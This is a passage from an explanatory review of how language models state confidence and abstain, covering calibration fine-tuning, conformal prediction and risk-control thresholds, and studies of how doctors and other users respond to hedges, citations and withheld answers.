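A hospital or law firm would benefit most from a model that learned honest confidence on cheap general questions and kept it in specialist work. The best test of this is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, in which Steyvers, Belem and Smyth fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The training questions came from academic subjects, school mathematics and general trivia. The researchers prepared them as follows:

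1. The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers recorded how many answers matched the most common one.
2. They looked up how often the most common answer was right at that level of agreement. On the academic questions, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
3. They trained the model to write its most common answer with that accuracy, plus or minus up to five percentage points, as its stated confidence.

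After training, the model needed only one attempt to give an answer and a confidence. The conversion from agreement to accuracy in the second step was essential for calibration. On new questions from the training fields, the ECE was 0.04–0.08 with the conversion and 0.23–0.40 without it. Discrimination was about the same with or without it, so agreement already ranked the answers well but overstated how often they were right. The conversion requires questions with known answers.

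The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. A doctor might use such a comparison to decide which of two cases needs a specialist. The table shows how each kind of training affected the percentages the model stated in fields it had not trained on. The medical questions came from MetaMedQA, the legal ones from LegalBench, and the last group from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

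| Training | ECE, medicine | ECE, law | ECE, misconceptions | AUROC, medicine | AUROC, law | AUROC, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Percentages | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Comparisons | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Training on percentages improved calibration in medicine and law but worsened it on common misconceptions, possibly because of the choice of training questions. The researchers removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left an unusually hard set. A model trained on that set could learn to state low confidence in general, which would improve calibration where the model had been very overconfident but worsen it where its confidence had been nearly right. The same selection probably contributed to the large improvements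 within the training fields, such as the fall in ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 in mathematics.

The gains in AUROC matter more than the gains in ECE, because recalibration could have corrected the overconfidence but not the ranking of answers by confidence. Training on both tasks improved this ranking in all three fields. But an AUROC of 0.66 in law means that, when a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the wrong answer still has the higher confidence about a third of the time.

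Training a model to compare its confidence between questions did not reliably improve the confidence percentages it stated, or vice versa. After training on comparisons alone, its percentages were no better on average. After training on percentages alone, it became slightly worse at choosing the question on which its repeated answers agreed more. Its choices matched its actual successes more often in medicine (0.74, up from 0.66) and law (0.74, up from 0.70) but less often on misconceptions, and the researchers report no overall change. A model with well-calibrated percentages therefore may not be able to decide which of a hospital's cases is more urgent to check.

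Joint training also improved Llama's confidence percentages, but the model's comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. The questions in all three new fields had fixed options, while doctors and lawyers often ask open-ended ones. Steyvers and colleagues leave abstention to future work, so a model with better percentages might still answer when it should decline.

### When better ranking comes with worse calibration

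In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) directly trained a model's stated confidence on questions about medical images. A model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the options, so they had it answer each question ten times in four situations, with the original or a black image and with the original or altered options. They then trained it to match its stated confidence to the share of right answers in each situation, using a squared-error penalty. Another term pulled confidence towards 50% to prevent extreme values.

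The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, a medical model. The training questions came from OmniMedVQA.

| Question set | Accuracy before, after | ECE before, after | AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 71%, 81% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46%, 46% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 24%, 23% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, the model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE rose. A training-free method that combined answers to differently worded prompts had an ECE of only 0.050 but an AUROC of 0.693. According to Senoglu and colleagues, such methods keep confidence close to the average accuracy, which lowers ECE but makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. They also favoured ranking by selecting the training settings with the highest AUROC. The pull towards 50% may have made their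 model, which was right 81% of the time, underconfident. Their model is the better choice for triage, and recalibration on known cases could probably lower its ECE.

On MedXpertQA, training failed to produce confidence scores that usefully ranked the answers. The ECE fell sharply, but a model could achieve that by stating low confidence in everything, and the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. The other methods, including another form of confidence training, did no better. Senoglu and colleagues think a model with about 20% accuracy has too little information to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on speech-language pathology questions. A hospital should therefore check a model's accuracy in a specialty before paying to train it to state its confidence there.

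## Can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and decide outside it which answers reach the user. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or its confidence score. These are the calibration questions.
2. Run the model on them and record a confidence score for each answer and whether it was right.
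3. Use these results to choose a threshold.
4. In use, release an answer if its score is above the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The scores only need to rank the answers well, because the calibration questions show how often answers above each threshold are right. Conformal prediction and risk control provide different forms of the guarantee that Demir's thresholds for legal citations lacked.

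### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers and limits how often the right one is missing from it. For each calibration question $i$, the developer computes the score $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the right option. With $m$ questions and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$q = \text{the } \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \dots, s_m$$

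For a new question, the set contains every option whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 99 calibration questions and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. A model that gives four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% would therefore produce a set of the first two. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however bad the model is.

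A bad model meets the target by producing large sets of answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic examination questions. The share of sets that contained the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. Papers on conformal prediction call this share "coverage", but it is not the share of questions a system answers. The table shows the results for a 90% target. The last column comes from a separate test in which each model answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about.

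| Model and language | Accuracy | Sets with the right answer | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Error rate, most confident 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56% | 90.5% | 63% | 23% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43% | 90.1% | 78% | 5% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 90.2% | 86% | 1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 90.0% | 89% | 0.2% | 54.3% |

Picking 90% of the options at random would also meet the target, so Jais's sets gave a reader almost no information. Recalibration didn't help much. It cut Qwen's expected calibration error on the English questions from about 0.39 to 0.07, but the average set still held 2.5 of the four options. The English and Arabic questions come from different examinations, so the gap in results between them may not be due to language.

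A system could abstain unless the set contains exactly one option, but the 90% guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes, so one-option sets can be right less often. Qwen's one-option sets were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. The larger sets, some of which contained every option, brought the average up to 90%.

### Risk control and the number of questions it needs

Risk control limits the selective error rate directly. Choosing a threshold with an observed error rate of 5% does not guarantee the same rate on other questions. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for three commercial decision models in 51 languages. The thresholds kept the error rate within 5% on half of the questions, but on the other half it exceeded 5% in about half of the cases.

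The remedy is to calculate a confidence interval and require its upper end to be below the limit. Suppose $n$ calibration answers pass the threshold and none is wrong. If the true error rate were $u$, the chance of this would be $(1-u)^n$. Setting that chance equal to $\delta$, the permitted risk of a false guarantee, gives the upper bound

$$u = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the bound falls below 5% once $n$ reaches 59 and below 1% once $n$ reaches 299. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this calculation to samples that contain errors.

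| Wrong answers among those accepted | Accepted answers needed to claim under 5% | Accepted answers needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers refer only to accepted answers. A system that answers 40% of questions needs about 150 labelled questions to produce 59 accepted answers. The model's true error rate must also be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true error rate of 2% would answer all 59 correctly only 30% of the time.

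Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too loose and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. A simple correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the developer needs 149 accepted answers without an error to claim an error rate under 5%, and 757 to claim one under 1%.

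### How well risk control works in tests

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested CIC, a method of this kind that resembles the earlier *COIN* (2025). They measured uncertainty as the semantic entropy of ten answers to each question, and split each question set into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows average results for five small open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using the Clopper–Pearson interval.

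| Model | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, 5% limit | Coverage, 5% limit | Splits with no valid threshold, 5% limit | Error rate, 10% limit | Coverage, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 | 9.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 4.3% | 57% | 0 | 9.2% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 4.0% | 18% | 34 | 9.0% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 | 9.0% | 61% |
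| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 | 7.1% | 13% |

Llama-3.1-8B made more errors overall than Qwen2.5-3B but could answer more than twice as many questions under the 5% limit, so its uncertainty scores must have been better at picking out its most reliable answers.

Vicuna-13B averaged 5.5% errors in the 14 splits that produced a threshold, which is above the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers all the splits, including those where the method finds no threshold. When a model barely qualifies, the splits that produce a threshold tend to be those where it happened to do well on the calibration half. A developer who gets a threshold only after several attempts therefore has reason to distrust it.

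Whether a threshold qualifies also depends on the interval used. To support a 5% limit, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs 59 accepted answers without an error, while the simpler Hoeffding bound needs 600. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions, the Hoeffding bound gave no valid threshold at that limit in any split for six of seven models. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, six of the seven averaged 3.7–4.2% errors while answering 24–72% of the questions. But the grading counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer, and a guarantee limits only the errors that the grading detects. A hospital that calibrated this way could release an answer with the wrong dose because the rest of the sentence matched the reference.

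The experiments also depart from the proof, which requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and the correction for trying several. Dong and Shinnou left out the correction because, they say, they used fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm checks every threshold, even after a failure, and keeps the loosest one that passes. The proof therefore does not cover it, although the measured error rates were mostly good.

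### Errors among all questions or among answered ones

A system can keep wrong answers rare among all questions by answering very little. The two rates are related by

$$P(\text{answered and wrong}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective error rate}$$

Suppose an AI legal assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 50 of those wrong. Only 5% of all questions led to a wrong answer, but half of the answers a lawyer could read are wrong. A vendor that promises an error rate below 5% should state whether that is a percentage of all questions or only of those answered.

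Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, note that earlier work on conformal abstention limited the rate over all questions. Their method targets the accuracy of the answers given. The developer first chooses what share of questions to answer, $1-\alpha$, and sets the threshold at the matching place in the ranking of $n$ calibration scores. This step guarantees the coverage and needs no answer key. The accuracy of the released answers is then at least

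$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ is the number of calibration answers that were right and $1-\beta$ is roughly the share of those that passed the threshold. If a model gets 500 of 999 questions right and answers half of them, and that half contains 75% of its right answers, the bound is about 75%.

This bound is weaker than it looks because the proof treats accuracy on the calibration questions, $c/n$, as the model's true accuracy. In the example, $c/n$ has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which the formula does not account for. The result is closer to a good estimate than to a guarantee with 95% confidence.

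The "geometry" in the title refers to how strongly, and in what direction, the parts of the network thought to store facts changed the model's internal representation of each token. Xu and colleagues measured these changes and trained a small separate model to turn the measurements into a confidence score. For Gemma-3-4B, the score's AUROC on six question sets ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities alone.

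The method had the highest accuracy of those compared when coverage was set between 10% and 90%. It averaged 75.0% on the questions it answered, so a quarter of the released answers were wrong, which is far too many for most medical or legal uses. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each question set to build the confidence score, before setting any threshold.

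### Withholding doubtful quotations of scripture

The same approach can determine when a system should withhold a quotation. Language models sometimes misquote the Qur'an and the Hadith, the recorded sayings and deeds of Muhammad. A 2025 competition tested systems on this problem but required a decision on every quoted passage. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, presented at the ICML conference in 2026) added an option to abstain.

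They combined published language model outputs with their own runs, for a total of seven runs, and abstained when too many runs disagreed with the majority. They chose the permitted level of disagreement on a calibration split, using a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of thresholds. Seven runs allow few levels of disagreement, so the correction makes the bound only slightly more conservative.

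When the system withheld 14% of passages, its accuracy on the rest passed the competition's leaderboard reference. This comparison is only approximate, because Rushdi and colleagues used the development questions and the labels for the official test are not public. When the system withheld 44%, accuracy on the rest reached 94% (56% coverage with a 6% selective error rate), and the bound supported thresholds around that level.

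The method misses any mistake that all the runs share, but the bound accounts for how often that happens on the calibration questions. A law firm could apply the method to case citations if it had a few hundred that lawyers had already checked.

### When the questions or the model change

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions and that the system processes both the same way. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means shuffling the old and new questions together would not change their statistical pattern. Even when this condition holds, a guarantee covers only the average over all questions, and the error rate within a particular group of questions can still exceed the guaranteed rate.

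In Mariya's study, Qwen's sets for Arabic questions met the 90% target overall but contained the right answer for only 78% of surgery questions. Testoni and Calixto set the same target for three large models on clinical questions. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% overall but 86.2% in infectious diseases, a shortfall that could be chance with 145 questions. Llama-3.1-70B reached only 85.5% overall and missed the target in every specialty, which they attribute to poor generalization from the calibration questions.

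*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the mix of questions changes after calibration. With a standard threshold, the error rate exceeded its 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds by topic and difficulty prevented this for two of three models on one set of science questions, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of those two models abstained on every question.

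Changing the order of questions can also push the error rate above its limit. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), two standard methods exceeded a 20% limit in all ten runs when medical examination questions arrived in a changed order, such as easy ones first. Moving a threshold to a different question set is riskier still. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that the error rate missed its 10% target in 14 of 16 such runs, and that in the other two the models abstained on almost everything. Adjusting the threshold during use did not help, because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new material.

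*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a shared conformal threshold missed its target in the harder languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language met the target in every language, but sent many more questions to people for some languages than for others.

A fixed confidence threshold can also be unfair without causing many errors. In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of everyday requests in English at a threshold of 90%, but 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Its error rate on the requests it handled was at most 8.1% in any language, so the main harm was that people had to handle more requests the model had interpreted correctly. Setting a threshold for each language that guaranteed an error rate succeeded in more than half of cases only with at least 300 labelled examples per language, and only for two of the three decision models.

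A guarantee can fail when a model's settings change, even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, with a target of 90% of answer sets containing the right answer. It varied the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and the numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory. When the thresholds were calibrated under the same settings as the final test, 90.2% of the sets contained the right answer. When they were calibrated under other settings, the average was 63.9%, and the worst choice of settings gave 50.8%.

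In the earlier four-option example, halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% become about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. The second option falls below the 15% cut-off and drops out of the set, although the model's ranking has not changed. Calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold restored the target in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger.

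*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves that a conformal threshold set for one version of a model loses only a limited amount of its guarantee on a new version, if both versions stay close to an ideal reference model. A hospital cannot compute that loss, because the reference model exists only in the proof. Recalibrating after the update restores the guarantee, so anyone who relies on a provider's model needs notice of each change and enough labelled questions to reset the threshold.

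## Do confidence scores, abstentions and citations help the people who decide?

When a model's confidence falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person, and most tests of thresholds assume that the person gets it right. Experiments with people can check this assumption, but they measure three different outcomes: trust (what people say about a system), reliance (whether they follow its answers) and decision quality (how often their own final answers are right).

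Trust in an AI tool, reliance on it and stated confidence do not always change together. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely in which higher agreement with the AI coincided with lower trust in it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, notes that reliance can change while stated confidence stays the same. A hospital that only asks its doctors whether they trust a new tool therefore learns little about whether they use it well.

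### Can people tell a right answer from a wrong one?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge whether a language model's answers were right. In the first experiment, 122 participants read answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a GPT-4o model and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.60, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' token probabilities.

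On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably contributed. The researchers picked questions covering the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM 2 50%, and participants had little way of knowing this.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

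These phrases changed people's estimates in the right direction. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Selecting trials this way only simulated a system whose wording consistently matches its confidence, and no participant used such a system.

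Matched wording helped people judge which answers to doubt, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants who also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. A confidence signal can improve a decision only if the user has another way to find the answer, such as professional knowledge, a reference work or a colleague.

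### What does "I'm not sure, but" change?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web for answers. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. In two of those groups, half the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

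| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Reported searching the web | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges reduced reliance and improved decisions. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. Trust in the system barely changed, but people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it. A vendor that chose its wording based on customers' willingness to use the product would therefore reject the version that led to the best decisions.

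Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, which suggests the hedges helped by making people more careful. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more.

The group without AI did best because the AI was wrong so often. People who saw unhedged replies were right 88.5% of the time when the AI was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. Without AI, the figures for the same questions were 77.9% and 64.7%. If these rates held for an AI with accuracy $a$, access to it would improve decisions when

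$$88.5a + 33.0(1-a) > 77.9a + 64.7(1-a)$$

which requires $a$ to exceed about 75%. Many current systems are more accurate than that on medical examination questions, but people might also check a more accurate system less.

The exact wording of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when it began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, so each may come from only about 25 responses. Still, a developer who turns probabilities into words should test how readers interpret them.

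Changing how a model's confidence is worded cannot help if that confidence is unrelated to accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system in a primary care clinic. The model's confidence rose during its conversations with patients but was not associated with the accuracy of its diagnoses. Showing that confidence to doctors would probably have reassured them without good reason.

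### How often do people open the sources?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), including three of the same researchers, later tested citations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with replies from a fictional model that was right half the time. The replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real and mostly accurate sources. The last column is calculated from the other two.

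| Reply | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as citations should. The best format depends on the model's accuracy. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would be right on about 74% of questions with both an explanation and sources, and on 69% with sources alone.

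Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no source in any of the four replies that included sources. Participants were right in 60.1% of cases when they opened a source and 49.2% when they did not, although those who chose to check may have been more careful anyway. When the model was wrong, participants who had opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong. Readers can take a link as evidence without opening it. In the earlier experiment on medical questions, participants opened a link in 31–35% of cases, depending on the group, but reported using the linked sources in 64–72%. Some may have read only the link titles. Surveys that ask professionals whether they check citations could similarly overstate how often they do.

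Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students were satisfied with answers they had not checked. The study is too small to compare the chatbots. Lawyers have more reason to check, since courts have fined some who did not, but these experiments do not measure how often lawyers check.

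### When a citation persuades a doctor of the wrong answer

Doctors who do read the sources can still be misled. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

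The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They did not do better than CORA alone, which was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians had rated.

The judgment of the citations was closely linked to what the physicians did next.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
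|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations that seemed supportive accompanied 93 useful changes and 15 harmful ones. That balance depends on CORA being right most of the time, so the same behavior would produce more harm with a less accurate system.

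The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician who already doubted their own answer might have judged a passage more generously. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. It also required the physicians to judge every passage, which a busy doctor might not do.

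*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial with a better comparison. Physicians first diagnosed five cases alone, then reassessed them with either the internet or the internet and RaDaR, a model specialised in rare diseases. The trial also measured the physicians' calibration as the average absolute difference between their confidence and the outcome. People, like models, can lower this score by claiming certainty, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that they reported their confidence more honestly.

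Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong adopted correct AI advice in only 10% of cases. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 85.6% of cases. The figures for CORA were 64.3% and 64.6%, but the tools and tasks differed, so the comparison does not show that citations caused the difference. Still, a warning that makes users more cautious about AI advice could be harmful where they already ignore good advice.

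### What happens when the system abstains?

The case for abstention is that a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI was a diagnostic classifier, not a language model, and it gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician chose treatments for three patients without AI and six with it. For 134 of them, the AI replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you".

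On conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its scores. Withholding the wrong scores restored some of that accuracy, but clinicians then missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Some clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. Seeing wrong scores also increased missed treatments, so the result does not show that abstaining was worse than giving the wrong score.

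The experiment also tested abstention under favorable conditions. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong score, and only about 11% of the withheld scores were right. A real confidence threshold would let some wrong scores through and withhold more right ones.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) had already found, with data from wildlife conservation, that people's accuracy depended on what they learned about the AI's prediction and its decision to defer. Simulations leave this out. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), for example, calculates from past records how many errors a confidence threshold would send to a clinician, but no clinician reviewed the cases. If $c$ is the coverage, $r$ the selective error rate and $h$ the person's error rate on the cases passed on, then

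$$\text{Combined error rate} = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

At its higher threshold, Model A from the earlier invented example answered 50% of the questions and got 20% of those wrong. If a perfect reviewer handled the rest, the combined error rate would be 10%. If the reviewer was wrong 38% of the time, as Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were without AI, it would be 29%. That is still better than the 40% for Model A alone, but most of the improvement from a perfect reviewer is lost.

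A system that always answers can also stop its users from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people on questions chosen because the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never said "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people with the advice abstain more, but still far less than people without it.

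The argument against abstention is that it leaves the hardest work to people, who may not want it or have time for it. In law, Demir's most cautious combinations of models sent more than half the questions to a person.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or abstained on some. When the AI sometimes abstained, participants who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted more of the advice they received, while those who rated it low tended to accept less.

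The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgment. The self-rated experts became less willing to accept constant advice as the experiment went on, but abstention slowed this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite field research in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because weighing it took too much effort.

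The advice in the finance experiment was always sound, and the AI abstained at random, so the experiment measures how people react to abstention, not how many errors it prevents. Participants also rated their own expertise, which is not the same as a professional qualification, so a bank would have to test its own analysts and customers separately. The professionals in the other experiments were clinicians, and their results may not carry over to lawyers, who can often look up a cited case before they file.
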